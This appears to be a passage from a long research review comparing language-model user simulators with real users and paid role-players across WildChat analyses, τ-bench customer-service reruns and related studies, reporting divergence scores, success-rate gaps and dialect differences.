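| Behavior (invented figures) | Real users, P | Simulated users, Q | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse commands | 60% | 5% | 1.491 | −0.124 |
| Detailed requests | 30% | 45% | −0.122 | 0.182 |
| Friendly messages with thanks | 10% | 50% | −0.161 | 0.805 |
| Total | | | 1.208 | 0.863 |

Language models playing the user leave out the terse commands that WildChat users give, which accounts for nearly all of the forward divergence. They also thank the assistant more often than WildChat users do, and this accounts for nearly all of the backward divergence.

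The Jensen-Shannon divergence combines both faults in one figure. It compares P and Q with their average, M, and takes the mean of the two results:

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In the example, M is 32.5%, 37.5% and 30%. The two KL divergences from M are 0.191 and 0.244, so their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.217. This divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, if the two kinds of user have no behavior in common.

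If the simulator never wrote a terse command, the forward KL divergence would be infinite. Mehri and colleagues avoid this by adding a small amount to every share, which also makes the two sets of shares look more alike. That is presumably why their KL figures are barely larger than their Jensen-Shannon figures. Without the added amount, the KL figures would be at least twice as large as the Jensen-Shannon figures on average. The Jensen-Shannon figures are therefore easier to interpret.

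### How far simulators are from real users

On coding, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028. Chance would produce a difference of roughly that size with 5,000 conversations spread over 500 groups, so by this measure the two sets behaved almost identically. The best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, GPT-5.4 by 0.248, and the worst simulator by 0.608.

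The gap was wider on writing, where two sets of real users differed by 0.020. UserLM-8b, a user language model, came closest to real users at 0.411, but its developers had trained it on WildChat, possibly including some of the same conversations. The best prompted simulator was again Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.466.

Separate scores for each facet show where the differences lie. These are the Jensen-Shannon divergences for coding.

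| Facet | Two sets of real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Background given | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Responses to answers | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.408 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.356 |
| Message functions (DAMSL) | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
| Message functions (SGD) | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

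Prompted models were fairly close to real users in what they asked for, but much less so in how they wrote. Of the three models, UserLM-8b had the most realistic style but the least realistic requests. The SGD differences are large, but even two sets of real users differ by 0.321 on that facet, so part of the difference must come from the method.

Mehri and colleagues also looked for words that distinguished groups of mostly real users from groups of mostly simulated ones. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse messages, purely transactional exchanges and blunt orders. It added users who greeted the assistant, thanked it, said goodbye and stayed enthusiastic throughout. But it also reproduced users who rejected a solution, pointed out errors or asked for an alternative.

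Some of the missed users probably sent one message and never came back. The distinctive terms for these groups include "did respond" and "determine evolution", which are probably left over from "did not respond" and "not enough data to determine evolution" after the analysis dropped common words. A simulator that keeps going until it reaches its goal will miss these people however well it imitates their style. The terms for invented behavior include "direct termination", so the describing model's input may have included the simulators' stop signal, which no real user sends.

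The size of the gap depends heavily on the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, GPT-5.4 differed from real users by only 0.054 on coding. They argue that raw text mostly reflects shared subject matter. This is plausible, but such a large dependence on the descriptions makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. The ranking of simulators is more reliable, since it hardly changed with other clustering algorithms or numbers of groups. The simulators were also at a disadvantage because they had only a summary of the goal, while a real programmer also had the broken program.

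Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each conversation reduced the gap on coding slightly, to 0.226. The improvement was small partly because many assistant models play similar users. Combining two very similar simulators didn't help at all.

### Training a model on users' turns

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built UserLM-8b, which has 8 billion parameters, by training a base model to write the user's turns rather than the assistant's. They used 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, after removing near-duplicates that included 81,196 conversations using a single template.

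A conversation with three user turns becomes four training examples. In the first, the model gets only a short statement of what the user wants, called the intent, and learns to write the opening message. In the second and third, it also gets the conversation so far and learns to write the next user message. In the last, it gets the whole conversation and learns to produce an end marker. The model thus learns when to stop from where real users left, usually without saying so.

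GPT-4o wrote the intents and kept them vague. For a user who typed "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria", the intent was only that the user wants recommendations of places to see in Algeria. A more detailed intent would encourage the model playing the user to copy it, but with no intent at all, researchers couldn't steer that model toward a task they wanted to test.

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with prompted assistants and, where they could, with people.

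| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that appear in only one of two opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | |
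| Sticking to the original question | 71.0% | 94.7% | |

The F1 score is high only if a model catches most of the real endings and rarely stops too early. GPT-4o almost never stopped, a known weakness of prompted simulators. Naous and colleagues cite *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that simulators tend to chat endlessly. That paper compared real messages from WildChat with messages that models wrote at the same point in the conversation.

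One test checked whether a simulator stayed in the user's role. The simulator asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. As the simulator, GPT-4o tried to answer in 61% of cases. In the last test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and the simulator had to insist on its original question. Neither test has a human baseline, and some real users would presumably answer the question or accept the new topic, so a perfect score may not be the most realistic one.

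The "people" in the table are PRISM's paid participants. PRISM is a useful check because UserLM-8b did not train on it, but it doesn't show how well the model imitates people with needs of their own. The ending test is especially doubtful because many PRISM conversations ended soon after the required two turns, which may reflect the assignment more than whether the participants were satisfied.

### The drop from 74.6% to 57.4%

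Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to test GPT-4o on 65 tasks, which were math word problems and short Python programs. Each simulator brought every task to GPT-4o ten times. GPT-4o succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers attribute the drop to UserLM-8b being a more realistic user.

But a weak simulator could also lower the score by conveying the task badly. Success fell from 85% to 46% on math and only from 70% to 63% on programming. Judging from the averages, about a third of the tasks were math, so math accounts for roughly 70% of the total drop. An assistant can't reliably solve the math problems without every piece of information, and UserLM-8b gave it only 76.5% of the pieces, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o.

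Real users leave things out too, so some of this may be realistic. But someone who needed the answer would probably notice a wrong one and supply the missing number. In 44% of its conversations, UserLM-8b also made demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name or a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users change their requirements too, but an invented requirement can contradict the original task.

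The setup also made the conversations harder than UserLM-8b alone would have. Naous and colleagues found the model's unfiltered messages too poor to use, so they discarded repetitions, stopped it from ending the conversation and rejected any message longer than 25 words. They set the word limit because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once, which real users sometimes do.

No people attempted the same tasks, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's score with real users would be closer to 57.4% or 74.6%. Researchers have since run customer-service tests with both UserLM-8b and recruited people, which allow a more direct check.

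### Why assistants make poor imitators

Naous and colleagues attribute the differences to assistant training. It rewards complete, orderly and cooperative answers, while users often write short, incomplete messages and expect the assistant to do the work. It also usually masks the user's words, so the model gets little training in writing them. A base model has learned from text by all kinds of people and doesn't have an assistant's habits.

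In one study, training a user model from the assistant version of Llama 3 8B instead of the base version reduced an AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the messages from 80.2% to 56.5%. Overlap with the wording of the intent rose from 2.7% to 8.9%. Mehri and colleagues found a smaller effect in models that had not been trained to play the user. On writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B differed from real users by 0.557 and the assistant version by 0.609. They tested only one pair of models.

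Naous and colleagues also claim that better assistants make worse simulators. Consistent with this, GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role more often than GPT-4o (80% compared with 39%). But in Mehri and colleagues' more recent comparison, two of the strongest assistants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were the most realistic prompted simulators, and smaller models from the same families did worse. The two results are compatible if assistant training makes it harder for a model to imitate users while greater general ability makes it easier.

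### Cheerful users and exaggerated moods

Coding and writing requests reveal little about emotional content. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 subjects, including mental health, job applications and poetry. Their test, realsim, uses 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with at least four user turns on one task. They compared these with conversations by UserLM-8b and three prompted assistants, each of which played both a generic user and one with a persona written for the task.

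The prompted simulators praised the assistant far more than real users did and often expressed joy. About 45% of GPT-4o-mini's turns would have to change category to match real users' feedback, compared with about 27% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for UserLM-8b. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with such simulators may make assistants look better than they are, since these tests rarely show how an assistant handles criticism or silence.

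GPT-5.2 came much closer on emotion. Depending on the persona, 2% to 5% of its sentences would have had to change category to match real users, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini and 3% for UserLM-8b. UserLM-8b had the right overall mix of emotions but did not reproduce how sadness varied by subject. Real users expressed sadness more often when they asked for songs or poems than when they asked for brand names, but the classifier may have picked up the mood of the requested lyrics rather than the users' own.

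Detailed personas made simulated users less realistic in some ways. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 as a generic user and 2,102 with a persona. GPT-5.2 also revealed many more personal details than real users did, and the persona widened that gap. UserLM-8b wrote only 90 words, partly because Liu and colleagues kept the 25-word limit, and its vocabulary was much more repetitive than real users'. It was still the closest to real users on most measures, although it had trained on some of the same data.

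Simulators also differ from people who are acting out a task. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, recruited 146 people to plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant, and had a language model do the same. The people more often worked step by step, while the simulators more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. Neither group had a real need, so a lack of need can't explain the difference. But the comparison is imperfect, because the people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulators talked only to OpenAI's.

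*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerate when told to play an upset user instead of a cheerful one, some far more than others. The paper studied τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a model plays the customer. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was "really upset right now". GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with behavioral instructions and 514 without them. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on which model plays the customer.

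Zhu and colleagues built profiles of 7,275 WildChat users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as writing "hmm" when hesitating, with examples from that user's messages. They then gave GPT-4o the goals of 600 real conversations and had it play the user, with and without the original user's profile. A GPT-4o judge compared each simulated conversation with the original on five dimensions and decided whether they matched. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%.

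The user's technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile, which inflates both averages and makes the profile's effect look smaller. On the other four dimensions (personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing), the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3% with a profile, leaving two-thirds of the comparisons unmatched. It is hard to know what a perfect imitation would score, because the judge might not always match two real conversations by the same person.

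The profiles also gave the simulator some information about the conversations it was tested on. Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the conversation under test but kept the commands. In 150 cases, the user had only that one conversation, so the commands described the messages that the simulator was trying to imitate. A simulator might do less well with a profile made without the test conversation.

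When Zhu and colleagues gave the profiles to simulated customers on τ-bench, the agent's success rate fell by an average of just over three points. In one case, a terse customer left out a warning not to change other passengers' bookings, and the agent canceled four reservations instead of two. The tasks differ from those in the UserLM-8b experiment, but more lifelike writing doesn't have to lower an assistant's performance by 17 points.

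These studies provide very little evidence about adversarial behavior. Both Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used the version of WildChat that excludes conversations flagged as toxic. None of the comparisons tested whether simulators try to misuse an assistant as often as real users do, or in the same ways.

### When the assistant disagrees

Simulated users aren't always too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said. A simulator continued each conversation from that point, and a model labeled whether the real and simulated users disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on their own view. Both users were responding to the same assistant message, so differences between assistants can't explain the results.

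Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Also dividing the replies by whether the assistant was right, as judged by another model, helps explain this difference.

| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, assistant right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, assistant wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
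| Endorsement, assistant right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, assistant wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while GPT-6 Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was correct. One real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The assistant agreed, and the user repeated the argument. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong.

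A test of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to give in to users, needs users who insist on false claims, but this simulator mostly applies pressure when the assistant is already wrong. An assistant could therefore pass without having to resist a stubborn, mistaken user.

The finding about correctness is more secure than the one about disagreement. After a challenge, GPT-6 Luna often replied that the assistant had misunderstood its request. If all such replies count as pushback, it responds to disagreement about as strongly as real users do. The effect of correctness remained under every definition of pushback Huang tried, though models rather than people did all the labeling.

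Simulators also differ from one another. In a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded about as strongly to disagreement as real users did, but pushed back more than twice as often overall. None of the simulators changed the subject, perhaps because the prompt kept them on topic, while 6% to 10% of real users did.

Showing GPT-6 Luna how real users had replied in similar situations didn't make it respond more to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better, reducing its pushback against endorsements of false claims from 56.6% to 41.3%. But it still disputed 52% of the assistant's mistaken challenges, almost as many as before.

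## Customer-service and medical tests rerun with people

Comparisons with WildChat show how simulated users write, but not whether an assistant succeeds more often with simulated users than with people. Measuring that requires tasks that both groups can attempt and whose results can be checked. In 2026, two teams did this by rerunning the customer-service test τ-bench with recruited people, instead of a language model, playing the customer.

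### How τ-bench works

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an AI agent can do the work of a customer-service representative. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a written policy that limits what it may do for customers, and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. The simulated customer gets a short description of who they are and what they want, which the agent never sees.

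In one of the shop tasks, the customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 left on their card. They want to split the payment across two cards. If the agent can't do that, they want to cancel the most expensive item. If that fails, they want to switch every item to its cheapest version, and if that fails, they will cancel the whole order. The agent's job is much easier when the customer lists all of these options in the first message than when they ask about splitting the payment and wait for an answer.

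When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state defined as correct for the task. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer was supposed to learn, such as a price. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, so it can fail because the customer forgot to ask for something.

### People in the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes the larger of the two studies, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a task, played the customer in a text chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations and let the researchers measure how much the groups differed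 from one another. The researchers then had 31 simulators, including UserLM-8b, talk to the same agent about the same tasks.

The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5 rated participants as having played their part with reasonable effort. One researcher labeled 51 conversations by hand and found 40 acceptable, six of which GPT-5 had rejected. Such screening is normal in paid studies, but here it may have removed some of the vague and careless people whom simulators have the most trouble imitating.

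### The User-Sim Index

The researchers compared simulators with people on four dimensions of behavior, using word lists and text patterns:

- **Communication style** covers things like the length of messages, polite words, and how often a message has three words or fewer.
- **Information pattern** covers how long the opening message is, how many order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers each message contains, and how much of the customer's text comes in the first two messages.
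- **Clarification** covers expressions of doubt and certainty, questions, and objections such as "are you sure?"
- **Error reaction** covers emotional words, accusations and changes of strategy.

If M is the simulator's figure on some measure and H is the people's, the score for that measure is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. For example, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. Polite words appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. Each dimension's score, D1 to D4, is the average over its measures.

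Two more components concern results. To compare success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. They call this the expected calibration error, or ECE. The last component, Eval, is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's and people's survey answers, as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

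USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The table gives the components for a few of the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31.

| Component | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 71.2 |
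| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Success rates, 100 · (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 60.3 |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of the distance between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and survey answers for nearly a quarter. A simulator can also do well on one component and poorly on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes in the study, yet it predicted the agent's success with people as well as one group of people did for another group. Someone who only wants to forecast success rates could therefore pick the wrong simulator by relying on the index.

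UserLM-8b did poorly even though it was among the most lifelike simulators in comparisons with WildChat. It used nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. It had learned from people making their own requests, but τ-bench requires it to follow someone else's detailed instructions.

### Terse people and polite models

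The transcripts show how such differences affect the agent's work. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for identification. A human participant typed only a name and ZIP code, was unsure which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences, confirmed which item to return and how to refund it, and finished in three turns.

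In an airline task, the agent brought up a reservation that didn't match the trip the customer had described. The human participant said so, and later answered another suggestion with only "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation.

GPT-4o didn't always sound calmer than people, though. The customer it played in a luggage exchange wondered whether they were cursed with bad luck and begged the agent to make their next email address work. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the rate for people, and changed strategy in 19.1%, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers interpret the changes of strategy as politely trying something else where a person would complain.

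In a subset of 50 tasks, participants used emotional words in only 1.3% of their messages. The study doesn't measure how adversarial users were, although in some tasks the customer asks for something that policy forbids.

### Higher success with simulated customers

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. The figure for people has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain a gap that large. The researchers conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode" by supplying all the information early and cooperating when things go wrong.

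The agent did worse with all four simulators trained specifically to imitate people than it did with people. This helps to interpret GPT-4o's lower success on math and coding tasks when UserLM-8b replaced a prompted simulator. On τ-bench, at least, the agent's success rate with people fell between its rates with prompted simulators and with specialized ones. The researchers attribute the low success rates to the specialized simulators' trouble with complicated instructions, not to greater realism, and those simulators' low scores on the index support this.

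τ-bench results also often differ from participants' own judgments. The agent passed 315 of its 495 conversations with people and failed 180. Participants judged 70.6% of the failures to be successes, and 33% of the passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. By these figures, the test result and the participant's judgment differed in nearly half of the conversations. Some of these differences are harmless, since an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request passes the test even though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. In other cases, the participant may have overlooked part of the instructions and so not noticed that the agent hadn't done it.

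Errors in the benchmark also contribute. *CUEing User Simulators* reused these conversations later in 2026 but could keep only 483, because the newer version of the test had dropped several tasks. Faulty tasks affect both people and simulators, but not necessarily equally.

Simulators were too generous when they filled in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% overall. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Part of the gap in human-likeness ratings may come from the website participants used, which also displayed traces of the agent's searches and checks. Some participants complained that these traces made its replies seem wordy.

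### Making the simulators more realistic

Telling the simulator how people behave made it less accurate in a test on 50 tasks. The Carnegie Mellon researchers gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt, based on their findings, that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

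| Share of messages, except where noted | People | Standard prompt | Realism prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Customer's words that come in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Expressions of doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of strategy | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Dashes | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |

The prompt brought politeness and the pacing of information closer to people's, but it made GPT-5-mini express doubt too often and show less emotion, even though it was told to show frustration. The fall in the index exaggerates some of these changes. Each measure's score depends on the ratio between two rates, so the drop in emotional words from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers that score from 100 to 70, though in 50 conversations this could be a difference of two or three messages. The larger error in success rates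 is more serious because it doesn't depend on counting rare words.

A narrower instruction may work better. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports the index for four scripted kinds of difficult customer. "Fragment", which presumably gives information in pieces, scored 72.0 on airline tasks and 79.6 on shop tasks, compared with 67.5 and 72.0 for the standard simulator. The "Emotional" customer scored only 60.2 and 66.6. This fits the transcripts, in which participants wrote briefly and in pieces far more often than they were upset.

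On some components, training has brought simulators closer to people than prompting has. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Osim-8B, on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources. It scored 93.2 on error reaction, close to the 93.5 for people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, compared Osim-8B with their own simulator and with newer general-purpose models, using a version of the index without the survey component. Osim-8B scored 80.4, MIMESIS 80.2, GPT-5.5 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 69.3. People compared with other people scored 91.8. DeepSeek-V3.1 had averaged 76.4 on the same five components in the original study. Communication style remains the weakest component, and even Osim-8B scored only 62.1 on it.

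Phan and colleagues also report a larger inflation of success rates. They give a success rate of 63.6% for an agent running on GPT-5.5 with people, and between 82.4% and 84.4% for the same agent with three leading general-purpose models as customers. But the original study measured exactly 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent, so Phan and colleagues probably reused its conversations. If they did, some of the 20-point gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. Their best result is that MIMESIS reproduced the success rates with people more closely than any other simulator they tested. But if the rates with people came from a weaker agent, matching them would mean that MIMESIS is harder to serve than people are.

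### What the word counts can miss

Counting words is transparent and easy to repeat, but it identifies behavior crudely. The index treats "instead" as a sign that the customer is changing strategy, so it would count one participant's request for the same luggage set "just in red instead", although the customer was only explaining the exchange. The error-reaction measures also cover every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The Carnegie Mellon researchers acknowledge this and say they don't know how often a match reflects a real reaction to an error.

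Dashes are a similar case, because they are common in text from language models and don't show that a message is formal. The researchers therefore ran a separate formality classifier, which labeled 70% of the standard simulator's messages and 52% of people's messages as formal. This supports their finding about style without relying on punctuation.

A more basic problem is that the index compares averages over many conversations, so a simulator could match people's average politeness and message length while individual simulated customers ask for the wrong thing. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested for such problems by planting ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a willingness to accept broken work. Evaluation methods from three other studies each detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined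 scores were higher for users who accepted broken work than for normal ones.

They also tried the measures from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* on users told to favor one agent and excuse its errors. A filter strict enough to admit only 5% of these faulty groups also rejected 90% of the normal ones. Their own measures did much better, but they had designed both the faults and the measures. Their tasks also involved building things like web apps and documents, not serving customers. Favoritism matters most when developers use simulated customers to choose between agents. Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent.

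### Participants in four countries

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o as the agent and first tested how much its success rate depends on which model plays the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers could therefore report success rates nearly 9 points apart for the same agent. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a better customer, or its training data may have included the published tasks.

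Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks. They chose the tasks by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer. They took three tasks at each level, from no successes to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. They recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect in the United States, and about 40 young adults in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks.

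The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans, only about 5 points below the simulated rate. But the simulator was further off in both directions on some tasks, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

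How the tasks were chosen explains part of the first error. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. New runs with the simulator would likely have produced a few successes too. Selection doesn't explain the drop to 39% on the tasks with three successes. Their 60% rate was slightly below GPT-4o's average for the whole test, so if luck had distorted it, new runs should have raised it.

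### Differences between groups of speakers

The simulated success rate was also much more accurate for some people than for others. The last column of the table shows the expected calibration error in percentage points.

| Participants | Agent succeeded | Average error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans who speak Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
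| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Speakers of Standard American English succeeded about as often as the simulated customers, so nearly all of the overestimate for Americans comes from speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two groups was widest among people aged 55 and over, whose success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively, although only 22 people that age spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

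The cause of the difference is unclear. The two groups of Americans wrote messages of almost the same length and used polite words about equally often, so the style measures that make simulators look unrealistic don't explain it. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. It may have misunderstood them, or they may have conveyed the written instructions differently. Since the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that dialect alone caused the gap.

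Differences between countries were not statistically significant, and the last column of the table should also be read with some caution. When forty people each do four tasks, they produce about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With samples that small, even a simulator with exactly the right success rates would show an average error of 7 or 8 points.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried two changes to the simulator's prompt. Polite words appeared in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages, about twice the share in real people's messages, so they told the simulator to be polite only once or twice per conversation. Success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. The simulator became more accurate for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but less accurate for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a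 name and a city from the relevant country reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6. Given the sample sizes, differences like these may be mostly noise, and they give no reason to think that a single prompt would suit everyone.

### Who caused the failures

The agent also failed for different reasons with simulated and human customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

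| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend much of their time correcting the agent's own mistakes. With people, the more common problem was a customer who misunderstood something, was ambiguous or did only part of the task. An agent could prevent some of these failures by asking better questions or repeating back what it was about to do.

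But some of the customers' errors probably came from the experiment itself. Participants had to learn an imaginary person's wishes, often with several conditions, from a paragraph of text. Someone returning their own skateboard has no such instructions to misread. Real customers can still be vague, forget things or change their mind, and the study doesn't separate these ordinary mistakes from mistakes in following the script.

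Suppose that none of the failures for which only the customer was responsible would have occurred with real customers. If the sample of 45 is typical, the agent's success rate with Americans would then rise from 45% to about 79%, far above the 50% it achieved with simulated customers. That assumption is extreme, but whether the agent does better with real customers than with simulated ones depends on how many of the failures came from role-playing.

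### Scripted patients and scripted customers

In a randomized study of medical advice by Bean and colleagues (2025), members of the public worked through written medical cases, some with a language model's help. The models did much better when given the cases directly than people did when consulting the same models. The written case gives a model all the relevant details, but a person consulting one has to decide which symptoms to mention. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how people would do with the models.

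The people in both the customer-service and medical tests were role-players with scripts, so the gap between simulated and real users in these settings is still unmeasured. It could be larger or smaller than the gap between simulated users and role-players.

Real customers and patients could plausibly do better or worse than paid participants working from a script. The script supplies details a real customer may lack, such as the order information and a plan for what to do if the first request fails. Paid participants also have a reason to see the conversation through, and on the Pittsburgh bus information phone line, paid callers completed more of their calls than the public did. But real customers know what they bought and would probably notice if the agent exchanged the wrong item, and real patients can feel their own symptoms. They also have more reason than a participant to correct the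 assistant's mistakes.

The User-Sim Index has the same limit. Its score of 92.7 for people measures how closely one group of role-players resembled another, so a simulator that reached that score would be imitating a paid participant playing a customer well.

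## Frustration and distress in staged and real conversations

The customer-service tests counted emotional and accusatory words, but the people in them were following a script and had no real order at stake. A bad assistant can still frustrate a paid participant within minutes, so researchers can induce frustration and study how people express it. Distress is harder to study because it usually begins before the conversation, and researchers can't ethically cause it. They have to rely on acting, model-written text, or records that are private and rare.

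### A shop assistant made bad on purpose

For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with an AI recommender. Participants had to pretend they were shopping for themselves and follow their own tastes. About one task in five went to a deliberately bad recommender. The researchers told it to misread a keyword slightly, ask tangential questions, insert fun facts and return to questions the shopper had already answered. In one conversation about black heels for a wedding, it told the shopper that brides in some cultures wear black shoes to show commitment until death. Its product search also used incomplete descriptions.

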